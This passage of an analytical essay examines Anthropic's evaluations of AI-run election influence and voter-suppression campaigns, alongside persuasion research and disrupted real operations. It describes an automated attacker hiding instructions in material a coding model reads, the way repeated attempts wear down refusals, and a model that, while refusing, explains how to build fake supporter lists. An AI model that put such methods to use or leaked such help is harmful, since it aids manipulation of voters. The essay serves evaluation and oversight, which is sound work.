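Anthropic gives no margin of error for any of the campaign scores, though it does for some other results in the same card. For example, it reports that Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% (plus or minus 5 points) of its multi-turn conversations in the election-integrity tests.

The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score gives a rough margin for a median of eight runs. It misses the true median, the one that a very large number of runs would give, only if at most one run falls below that median or at most one falls above it. Each run is equally likely to fall on either side, so the chance of zero or one below is (1 + 8)/256, and the chance of zero or one above is the same. Together they come to 18/256, or about 7%, so the range contains the true median about 93% of the time.

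The invented runs used earlier to explain the median had a median of 23.5, the same as Opus 5's real suppression score. Their second-lowest score was 19 and their second-highest was 26. If Opus 5's actual campaigns varied that much, its result would be indistinguishable from those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic seems to interpret its results similarly, since it calls Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 and only slightly ahead of the other two models.

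Mythos 5.1's lead on suppression is probably real, because 29.5 is well outside that invented interval. Its lead on polarization is much less certain. Publishing two more numbers per scenario would show how far readers can rely on the 2.5-point difference, which matters because Anthropic judged the two models it separates very differently.

### "Substantial human direction"

In July, Anthropic judged that a real influence campaign using Opus 5 would still need "substantial human direction" at many stages. It makes a stronger claim in the introduction to that part of the card, where it places the helpful-only version "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation.

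Opus 5 earned 73% of the available points on suppression and 81% on polarization. Anthropic's judgement of "well below" can still be right, because the totals don't show how the lost points were spread across items. Suppose a rubric has eight items worth four points each. A model that gets three points on every item scores 75%, but every item has something wrong with it, and a person might have to step in at every stage. A model that gets full marks on six items and zero on the other two has the same total but would need help in only two places. Anthropic had the item scores, which could distinguish these cases, when it made its judgement.

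The July judgement is harder to reconcile with September's. In July, Anthropic used nearly the same words about human direction as it had in April, when the leading models met about half the criteria on an easier test. Then, on September 1, it placed Mythos 5.1 in the range associated with Tier 2, the level at which a model can run a deceptive operation from end to end. On polarization, the results described as "well below" and "within the range" differed by 2.5 points out of 32.

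One explanation is that the last few points on the scale are the hardest to gain, so a small increase there represents a large gain in ability. Another is that the July judgement rested mainly on the suppression score, or on what Anthropic's staff saw in the transcripts. The Opus 5 card gives the scores and the conclusion but not the reasoning that connects them.

### A range with no published limits

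According to the Fable 5.1 card, Mythos 5.1 "scored within the range associated with our Tier 2 threshold". The section reporting this result defines both tiers in words but doesn't give the corresponding scores. The July card for Opus 5, which introduced the 32-point scale, doesn't mention the tiers in its section on the same test, so its readers had no way to know which score would count as a warning.

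The two judgements allow a guess at where the Tier 2 range begins. If each scenario has its own range, those ranges stayed the same between July and September, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both scored below them, then the Tier 2 range would begin above 24.0 and no higher than 29.5 on suppression, and above 26.0 and no higher than 28.5 on polarization. Opus 5.5 probably scored within the same two intervals, so its ranking alone isn't enough to determine whether it reached the Tier 2 range.

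The section also gives no explicit verdict on Tier 1. Anthropic says the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 "demonstrates operational capability in running influence campaigns". A model that earns around 90% of the points for running one has very likely automated more than half of the infrastructure, so Tier 1 seems to have been reached, perhaps by an earlier model. An explicit verdict would help, because Tier 1 doesn't depend on what real people believe and some of the doubts about Tier 2 don't apply to it.

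thezvi has made the general complaint about missing cut-offs most directly, though about other risks. Reviewing the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi describes how Anthropic collects data, sees that the numbers have gone up and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. On biology, he wants to know what higher number would have triggered the next level. On cybersecurity, he asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind and where the threshold will be next time. He isn't accusing the company of getting these cases wrong. He agrees with its biology decision, thinks that most such decisions turn out well, and admits that he doesn't know how to find the right cut-off for cybersecurity.

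thezvi objects to the verdict on AI research, where one of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of its research and development. He points to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that nobody could confidently deny, given that interval, that the threshold had been met. Anthropic disagreed in the system card. According to thezvi, it announced the day after the release, in an update to the filing for its stock offering, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders could follow this dispute because the threshold and the uncertainty were both public, but they cannot argue about the result of 28.5 out of 32 in the same way.

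A rigid cut-off has drawbacks. A score can be high because the rubric is too generous, and experts who read the transcripts may notice things the total doesn't reflect. A developer could publish the cut-off in advance and still overrule it, provided it explained why. The need to keep methods secret isn't much of an obstacle to publishing it, because the full rubric might help someone running a real campaign, but knowing that Tier 2 starts at, say, 27 points wouldn't.

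### What saturation supports

One of Anthropic's two reasons for calling the Tier 2 result inconclusive is that the test appears to be saturated. The model performs at or near the highest level the simulation can measure, so the test no longer clearly separates levels of ability close to the threshold.

The scores support this, at least for suppression. If the rubric awards only whole points, a median of 29.5 means that at least four of the eight campaigns scored 30 or more, which left them no more than two points to gain. Polarization scores were slightly further from the maximum. Their median of 28.5 means only that at least half the campaigns scored 29 or more, so the test still had some room to measure higher performance. However, the last few points may be unobtainable in practice if the simulated platforms ban some accounts whatever the model does.

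The meaning of a near-maximum score depends on where the Tier 2 threshold lies. If the threshold is above the test's maximum score, the test is too easy, and a model could get full marks and still fall short of Tier 2. If the threshold is below the maximum, a model with a near-maximum score has passed it as far as the test can measure, and saturation hides only the margin. Anthropic's description favours the second case, because a score can fall "within the range" for Tier 2 only if that range is on the test's scale.

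On either reading, saturation supports "not shown" at most, and gives no reason to believe "not reached". The model's full ability, C, may still be rising after the test score, T, has stopped. A saturated score is more likely to understate a model's ability than to exaggerate it, so it is nearly useless as an upper limit on misuse.

Anthropic introduced the revised influence test in July and described it as apparently saturated on September 1. It had previously retired a saturated benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in what a model reads, because Claude models had scored at or near the top for several releases, and it now uses a more varied replacement. That saturation was mostly good news because high scores meant the models resisted attacks. In the influence test, high scores mean that a model can do something harmful, so the developer can no longer measure that ability when it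 most needs to.

### What the simulated users support

Anthropic's other reason is that Claude models, not people, played the targets of the campaign. Tier 2 includes outcomes that only people can experience, such as coming to trust the model or holding a changed belief after the conversation ends. A model that performs well with simulated users may not perform as well with real ones.

This is the better of the two arguments for withholding a Tier 2 verdict. The test gives good evidence of whether a model can run an operation, but little evidence of whether it can win people's trust or change their beliefs for long. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) gives some independent reason for doubt. AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether these campaigns move public opinion remains an open question.

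Simulated users might be easier or harder to persuade than people, and nobody knows which without a comparison. So this reason, too, supports "not shown". To support "not reached", Anthropic would need evidence that the model fails to win people's trust or change their beliefs.

If simulated users can't establish Tier 2, no score on this test could have done so, not even a perfect 32. The test can still rule Tier 2 out, because a model that can't keep its accounts running fails the operational part of the definition, whatever effect it might have on people. Anthropic could therefore reasonably clear Opus 5 without human participants. But the company knew about this limitation before it tested Mythos 5.1. If it had said in July that a score in the Tier 2 range would lead to a different kind of test, it would have announced "inconclusive" as the outcome in advance. Because the argument came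 after the score, it looks more like a reason made up to explain the result, even if it wasn't.

Tier 2's criteria may not be the right ones. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interview Clemson University researchers who tracked fabricated stories from a Russian campaign through social media and into Google searches. According to the interview's introduction, Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and mostly try to change what they talk about. A model could be very good at that without meeting the part of Tier 2 about long-term belief. Voter suppression may not need a lasting change of belief either, since a supporter who feels discouraged for one day can miss the vote.

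The two reasons widen the range of possible risk, and together they are not reassuring. Saturation means the model may be more capable than its score indicates. Because the users were simulated, its campaigns may be either more or less effective than the score suggests.

### What an inconclusive result calls for

A developer that can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold still has to decide how to release it. Let K be the loss from adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and H the harm from omitting them if the model is at Tier 2. If p is the probability that the model is at Tier 2, the safeguards are worth adding when p × H is greater than K. If H is ten times K, p has to exceed only 10%. A score in the Tier 2 range on a saturated test would make it hard to argue that p is below 10%.

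Anthropic took roughly this approach elsewhere in the same card. It judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its higher biology threshold, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. In cybersecurity, it chose a wider safety margin because the model had improved, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests.

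Anthropic says it is continuing to enhance its mitigations against influence campaigns while it develops a more realistic test. It doesn't name those mitigations in this section or say what a confirmed Tier 2 finding would require, so readers can't tell from the section whether the "inconclusive" classification postponed stricter measures or made little difference.

The case for restraint is that precautions against political manipulation have unusual drawbacks. Honest campaigns also plan messages for particular groups and schedule posts weeks ahead, so a classifier that blocked all such work would mostly affect legitimate users. Closer monitoring of coordinated accounts would fit the risk better. The fully trained version of Mythos 5.1 also refused the campaigns, so Anthropic wasn't relying on the Tier 2 verdict alone. But the safety argument depends on safeguards once a capability test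 is no longer reassuring, and the test had stopped being reassuring by September, whether or not the model was at Tier 2.

Anthropic's rule for AI research would probably have led to a different judgment. According to the filing that thezvi quotes, the AI research threshold is met when the company observes or expects the specified level of progress. If the same rule had applied to manipulation, Anthropic would have had to consider in September what its next few models would be able to do. Scores had risen so quickly since July that it would have been difficult to conclude that none of those models was likely to reach Tier 2.

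### Outside checks

Independent evaluators corroborated Anthropic's results on the first version, but the strength of that evidence depends on their method. If they ran the same campaigns on the same simulated platforms, they checked Anthropic's scoring and reporting but kept its simulated users and ceiling. Building their own platforms and writing their own rubric would have been a much stronger check.

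Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that it describes outside testers' specific contributions in the relevant sections, but the section on influence campaigns describes none. Although outsiders may still have tested the model for this risk, the published evidence for the "inconclusive" verdict comes from Anthropic's own runs.

METR (2026) shows how much more an outside evaluation can disclose. In its summary of its work on Opus 5.5, METR states that it had access for 10 business days, used five tasks to test the model's capability and received no payment. It also says that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR signed off on the final version. The evaluation dealt with AI research, so it has no bearing on elections. METR adds that it didn't set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Even a well-documented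 outside test of influence campaigns could leave the Tier 2 question unresolved unless the evaluators knew which score counted as Tier 2 and had permission to say whether the model had reached it.

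## From simulated audiences to real voters

To do harm, a voter-suppression campaign has to produce material that passes as the work of ordinary voters and keep accounts running to spread it. The material then has to change what real people believe or feel, and some of those people have to stay home as a result. Anthropic's simulated campaign test mainly covers the writing and the accounts, which is one reason its Tier 2 result was inconclusive.

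A campaign can target many people but change few votes. Suppose one uses accounts run by an AI model to discourage a candidate's one million supporters from voting. If 1% of them pay attention, 5% of those feel discouraged, and one in five of the discouraged doesn't vote, the candidate loses 100 votes. A more capable model might run ten times as many accounts, but the extra accounts may achieve very little if only the same 10,000 people pay attention.

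### Writing that passes as human

Language models could already write election disinformation by 2024. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) divided an operation into news articles, fake accounts, posts and replies. They wrote 2,200 malicious prompts, called DisElect, and gave them to 13 models. Some prompts asked for false information about when, where or how to vote in a particular area. Others asked for invented accusations against members of the UK Parliament.

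Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also refused harmless election requests, and they were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective.

The researchers also asked 2,340 people to judge whether election disinformation came from a person or a model. For almost all the models released since 2022, people failed to recognise the model's text more than half the time. Text from two models passed as human more often than text that people had written.

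This removed a large labor cost. Russia's Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign, according to Williams and colleagues. Its content reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone, yet researchers still debate what effect it had. The DisElect participants judged only who had written a text, so we can't tell from their answers whether such material changes anyone's mind.

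### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments testing whether a model can change people's beliefs and behaviour. The experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

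For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. For the other half, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards they asked for each participant's opinion again and offered a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus.

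The policy experiments come closest to elections. In the table, "switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards. "Strengthened their view" covers everyone else, and means they moved at least halfway from their starting score to the end of the scale.

| Outcome on public policy | Information cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
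|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The model was more effective than the cards at changing opinions and collecting signatures, whether or not it had instructions to manipulate. The differences in donations could be due to chance. Effects on action were also smaller than effects on opinion, even though signing a petition takes far less effort than voting.

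The model's success in one subject did not reliably predict its success in another. When it was instructed to manipulate, the odds that someone switched sides were 3.4 times as high with the model as with the cards in the finance test, 2.1 times as high in public policy and 1.4 times as high in health. Without those instructions, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's health preferences. Results from India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

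Using manipulation more often did not make the model much more persuasive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. Participants in the two groups changed their minds at about the same rate. They tended to change their opinions less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it cast doubt on other sources of information or blamed an outside group. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear or guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

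The counts of manipulative replies are also approximate, because another model classified the replies. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Even so, the results suggest that a rubric for simulated campaigns that gives points for manipulative technique might not reward the campaigns that would influence the most people.

Akbulut and colleagues also repeated the policy conversations with a language model playing the participant. Manipulative techniques then appeared in 64.5% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it wasn't, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones. The researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively because no person would read its replies, which may explain part of the gap. Replacing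 people with simulated users can therefore change how the tested model behaves, as well as how its audience reacts.

The study doesn't establish an upper bound on misuse. The researchers steered Gemini 3 Pro through its system prompt and don't describe a helpful-only version. They suggest that built-in safety guardrails may have made the model less engaging on health, so at least some of its safeguards were probably active. They also say they did not assess using models to produce content for influence campaigns. A misuser with a helpful-only model might get better results, but explicit manipulation helped only slightly in the study, which is a reason to doubt that the gain would be large.

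### How far a conversation can change political opinions

Newer models have changed people's opinions in conversation more than skilled people have. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to argue for positions on UK policy. Compared with a neutral chat, the models shifted opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9, although both groups had time to prepare and could win cash prizes.

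The models beat the debaters by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

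This matters for influence operations because a fake account on social media can rarely send someone 300 words at a time for 15 minutes. Short posts would remove most of the model's advantage over a skilled person. The model would still be much cheaper, and a single operator could hold thousands of conversations with it that each worked about as well as one with a champion debater.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study also led by Hackenburg, had helped establish that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it found that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size.

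More of the effect remains over shorter periods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for immigration. Attitudes shifted by 0.363 scale points immediately, and 0.206 points of that shift (57%) remained after five weeks. A campaign that began a month before an election could therefore retain much of its early effect on election day.

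Opinions about candidates seem harder to change. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Talking to the pro-Harris version for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. Similar experiments during elections in Canada and Poland produced larger effects.

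Refusals may offer little protection against this kind of persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots based on four models carried out the persuasion task in every conversation. Arguing about immigration or the minimum wage is ordinary political activity, so there is no obvious reason for a model to refuse. A misuser who needs only one-sided arguments could therefore get them from a release model without a jailbreak.

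### From opinions to turnout

Someone can change their mind without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could affect actions, using real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and nuclear disarmament. Participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page for a signature to count. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

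The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Across versions of the conversation, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. The experiments compared only 15 versions in one and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result is still reason enough not to infer an effect on turnout from an effect on opinion.

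The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who did. Voter suppression also targets people who already hold a view, but it tries to stop them from acting on it, which the petition experiments never attempted. Discouraging people from voting could be easier than getting them to sign a petition, since staying at home takes no effort, or harder, since many people vote out of habit.

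Direct evidence on turnout is scarce and comes from attempts to inform or encourage voters. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot with official information about the state's November 2024 referendums. It helped them answer detailed questions about the measures but had no clear effect on whether they reported voting. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, in which people who used an AI voter guide reported a greater intention to vote. The two findings are compatible because it is easier to intend to vote than to do it.

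The best comparison for actual turnout is text messages, an older technology. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that they raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points. If a campaign discouraged people as effectively as those texts encouraged them, a candidate would lose 250 votes for every 100,000 supporters the campaign reached, enough to decide a close race for a state legislature or a city council. The campaign might also concentrate on the few close districts.

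### Influence operations that Anthropic has found

Real operators already use models to write material and to build and manage networks of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included state propaganda bodies, commercial firms and individuals. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

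The operation closest to Anthropic's simulated campaign came from Kenya. One person had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Some praised a government minister, and others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic concluded that the campaign never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers.

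In a larger operation, an Istanbul-based technology company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform targeting Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, but the operators could order artificial views. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to communities of real users.

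A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. The United States was one of its main targets. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The Kenyan campaign was rated Category One, and the Malaysian and French campaigns Category Two. The highest-rated operation, at Category Four, was a Russian one in the Central African Republic that broadcast its material daily on an established radio station. The station already had listeners, so the quality of Claude's writing doesn't explain the operation's advantage in reach.

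The 2025 operation with more than 100 AI-run personas fits the same pattern, since its content never went viral. These cases are consistent with the view that getting attention now limits such operations more than writing content or running accounts does. They provide less evidence about voter suppression, because Anthropic describes none of the nine operations as mainly an attempt to keep people from voting.

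### Before the 2026 midterms

Anthropic's findings stop in August 2026, so they don't cover the last two months before the US midterms on 3 November. By August, American campaigns were openly using AI to talk to voters. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) reported in July that companies were training bots to sound like candidates and hold personal text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. The bots also collected information about what each voter wanted.

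In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election earlier that year, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot that identified itself as a virtual assistant to support Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters and that over 10,000, or about 0.9%, had responded.

In the experiments on UK policy, everyone in the treatment groups had a conversation because the researchers paid them to take part. If each of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had shifted by the same 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone who received a text would have been about 0.12 points. The true figure could be lower, because many of the replies were probably shorter than the experiments' 14-minute conversations. The texts may also have influenced some people who never replied.

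These campaigns made their case in public and were not influence operations. A covert operator would face the same low response rate and also risk losing accounts, but could lie about who was writing and might use fear or anger to get more replies.

### Why detected cases undercount misuse

Anthropic can detect an operation only if part of it passes through Claude. An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer, and Williams and colleagues expected many disinformation operations to run this way. Other operators move between companies' platforms. Anthropic began its Kenyan investigation after OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after being banned. Anthropic found the Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside researchers.

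Anthropic also chose the nine cases because they were notable or new, so they are neither a full count nor a representative sample. The company cannot directly see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public reporting, data from other companies and its own searches to measure reach. Its conclusion that the Kenyan campaign influenced no real people is therefore stronger than its evidence can easily support.

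Investigators may also be more likely to miss the skilled operations. Suppose there are 100 operations, 80 clumsy and 20 skilled, and investigators find 60 of the clumsy ones but only four of the skilled. Clumsy operations then make up 94% of the known cases but only 56% of the unknown ones. Anyone who judged the threat from the known cases would greatly underestimate the operators' skill.

Early detection has a similar effect. Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach is partly a result of that intervention. Those campaigns might have failed anyway, but it is impossible to tell from their engagement figures.

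The number of operations is probably too low, but the engagement figures for some of them are too high. Fake accounts like and share one another's posts, and firms that sell influence have a reason to exaggerate their results.

### The ethical limit on testing suppression

The most direct test of suppression would be to expose some voters to a discouraging campaign before a real election, leave others alone and compare their turnout. Researchers can't ethically do this, or try out a campaign on real social media, because either could keep people from voting. Akbulut and colleagues apply the same principle in their own work, writing that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible.

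The necessary size of the trial makes the problem worse. Suppose turnout is normally about 50% and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.25 points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they would need in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.0025² ≈ 627,000

If the campaign had the effect the trial was designed to detect, the experiment would cause about 1,570 people in the treated group not to vote. Information about who had voted before would reduce the number of participants needed, but the trial could still succeed only by stopping some people from voting. The calculation also shows why a survey of a few thousand people can miss a small effect on turnout.

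Debriefing participants (telling them afterwards what the researchers did and why) would not solve this. A debriefing after the election would come too late. One before it might not fully undo the discouragement, and some people would never receive it. In the first petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 339 of 8,412 participants (4%) left after being assigned to a conversation. In a suppression study, people who left at that stage could still believe something false on election day.

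Consent has limits as well. Akbulut and colleagues misled participants about the purpose of the tasks and invented the charities, investment funds and supplements. No donation or investment took place. An ethics committee oversaw the work, and participants watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and passed a quiz on it. This kind of deception is easier to justify because the false beliefs are about things that don't exist, and the researchers can correct them before anyone acts on them elsewhere.

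A fictional election would extend that approach to voting. Participants would consent to a study that might include misleading messages, then spend several days on an imitation social network with invented candidates. Some would see a campaign run by a helpful-only model, some would see one run by experienced people with the same budget, and the rest would see neither. Voting would require a little time or money, so participants would be tempted not to vote. The researchers would record who voted and debrief everyone at the end.

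This design could measure uplift over human campaigners and show whether discouraging messages affect behaviour as well as opinion. It could also detect large effects with far fewer people. With turnout near 50%, about 9,800 participants in each group would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points.

A study with paid participants and invented parties could not predict how many people would stay at home in a real election. Nobody has a lifelong loyalty to an invented party, and paid participants pay more attention than people scrolling past a post. They may also suspect manipulation because they know they are in a study. Some of these differences would make the campaign look too effective and others not effective enough, so the result would not be an upper bound on real harm. An ethics committee might also forbid the model's most aggressive messages, which would lower the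 measured effect relative to what a misuser could achieve.

A fictional election would be most useful for checking the simulated voters against real people. Testers could show the same campaigns to people and to Claude models playing voters, then compare how the two groups ranked them. If the rankings matched, a simulated test could at least identify the more dangerous campaigns. If people ignored the campaigns that the simulated voters found most discouraging, testers would need to rebuild the simulated voters before relying on their reactions.

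## Testing the deployed model and reading the two results together

A helpful-only test estimates what a misuser could do if the release model cooperated. Developers need other tests to measure how often it does. Anthropic runs two for elections. One sends the model single messages, and the other has a simulated user press it over a whole conversation.

### Single prompts, harmful and legitimate

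The single-message test has 600 prompts, modelled on how people use Claude during elections. Half break Anthropic's rules, for example by asking for election misinformation. Anthropic describes the other half as legitimate requests, such as those for campaign content or material that encourages civic engagement.

Without the legitimate half, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. It could also do well by refusing any message that mentions polling places, which would make it useless to an election office trying to tell people where to vote. Refusals like these mostly hurt honest users, since someone planning misuse can switch to a less cautious model.

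The table gives the results Anthropic published in September 2026. The first three columns of figures are for models without a system prompt, which is how outside software can use them. The last column gives results with the Claude.ai system prompt.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Legitimate prompts refused | Conversations handled appropriately | Conversations, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
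| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 88% | 93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% | – |

With the system prompt, every model Anthropic tested handled all the harmful single prompts safely. Fable 5 was the most cautious and refused two of the 300 legitimate prompts (0.67%).

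### One failure in 300

Mythos 5.1's score of 99.67% means it failed on one harmful prompt. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.66 points, which would put the top of the range above 100%. The usual formula works badly when failures are this rare. An exact calculation gives a 95% range for the true failure rate of roughly 0.01% to 1.8%.

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts would still pass all 300 about one time in 20, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Zero failures in 300 prompts therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. If users sent 100,000 harmful election requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 harmful answers.

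These figures are too close together to rank the models. Fable 5 handled 99.33% of the harmful prompts safely in the results Anthropic published in July and 100% in those from September, a difference of two prompts. The test is saturated and can now show only that recent Claude models nearly always handle plainly harmful election requests safely.

The 1% limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Someone who expects a refusal will word the request differently and may not ask for the harmful part until several messages into the conversation.

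### Conversations that escalate

For the Opus 5 release in July, Anthropic added a test of twelve scenarios, including targeting voters by psychological profile, writing code to help clone an official's voice, and packaging invented election claims so that they spread. A simulated user asks for a little more with each message. Anthropic runs each scenario ten times, varying the user's personality and the length of the conversation, for 120 conversations in total.

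All the models do worse in these conversations than on single prompts. If Anthropic marks each conversation as a pass or a fail, Mythos 5.1's 90% means about 12 of the 120 failed. The differences between models are small enough that they could be due to chance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of the same model, yet they scored 88% and 93% without a system prompt.

Anthropic's policy experts read Mythos 5.1's conversations across all areas of misuse and found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It also seemed slightly more easily persuaded than Mythos 5 by a respectable reason for a harmful request. In conversations about influence operations, it helped with the ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but declined to make the accounts look as if they belonged to independent people.

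Partial help of this kind is often the right response. When a user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations, Mythos 5.1 worked on the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. Another user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining, but in refusing, it described how someone could put such a list together, so a grader who checked only for a refusal would have passed the conversation.

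The system prompt made little difference to the election conversations. Mythos 5.1 scored 90% without it and Fable 5.1 scored 88% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. It had a large effect in other areas, raising appropriate responses from 84% to 100% in child safety conversations and from 60% to 94% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had written specific instructions on self-harm into the prompt, but the card mentions none on election misuse. Adding some would be an easy improvement for Claude.ai, but it wouldn't affect operators who connect their own software to the model, as anyone running hundreds of accounts would probably do.

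Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on election integrity, though within the margin of error. In its wider multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 got worse at handling influence operations. In November, thezvi noticed that Fable 5.2's safeguards scores had slipped somewhat and found it odd that Anthropic had allowed this. He wasn't worried, because most of the rates were still very high and he suspected that the answers marked as failures were often right.

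### Trying again after a refusal

A misuser doesn't have to stop at one conversation. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting a response that Anthropic would count as a failure, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such response in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

But the attempts are probably not independent. Twelve failures in 120 conversations could mean that one run failed in every scenario, or that one scenario failed all ten times and another failed twice. In the second case, a misuser seeking the help tested in the weakest scenario would get it every time, and most others would get nothing however often they tried. Anthropic doesn't publish the results by scenario, so readers can't tell which case is closer. The overall 90% is also less certain than a sample of 120 suggests, because the conversations cover only twelve scenarios.

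A different security test shows how strongly failures can cluster in particular scenarios. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker that hides instructions in the material a coding model reads. The attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have failed at least once, but only 13 did. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. With equal chances, that rate would make at least one failure in every scenario almost certain, yet 17 scenarios had none.

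A person can also learn from each refusal and so succeed more often than independent attempts would. But repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice the account. The 65% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small failure rates add up, and is not an estimate for real misusers.

A campaign also needs more than one bad response. Suppose an operator needs 20 separate pieces of work and has a 65% chance of getting each one in ten attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the chance of getting all 20 pieces would be 0.65²⁰, or about 0.02%. If one way of asking worked for everything, the chance would be close to 65%. Some responses counted as failures are also useless to the operator, because they are vague or contain nothing that a search engine wouldn't find. To measure the harm, testers would have to count the failures and judge how much each one would help a campaign.

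### What refusing the campaign task shows

Anthropic's fully trained models refuse its simulated campaign task. In April it wrote that its latest models "refused nearly every task" with safeguards and training in place. In the July and September system cards, it says only that the fully trained models refused to engage.

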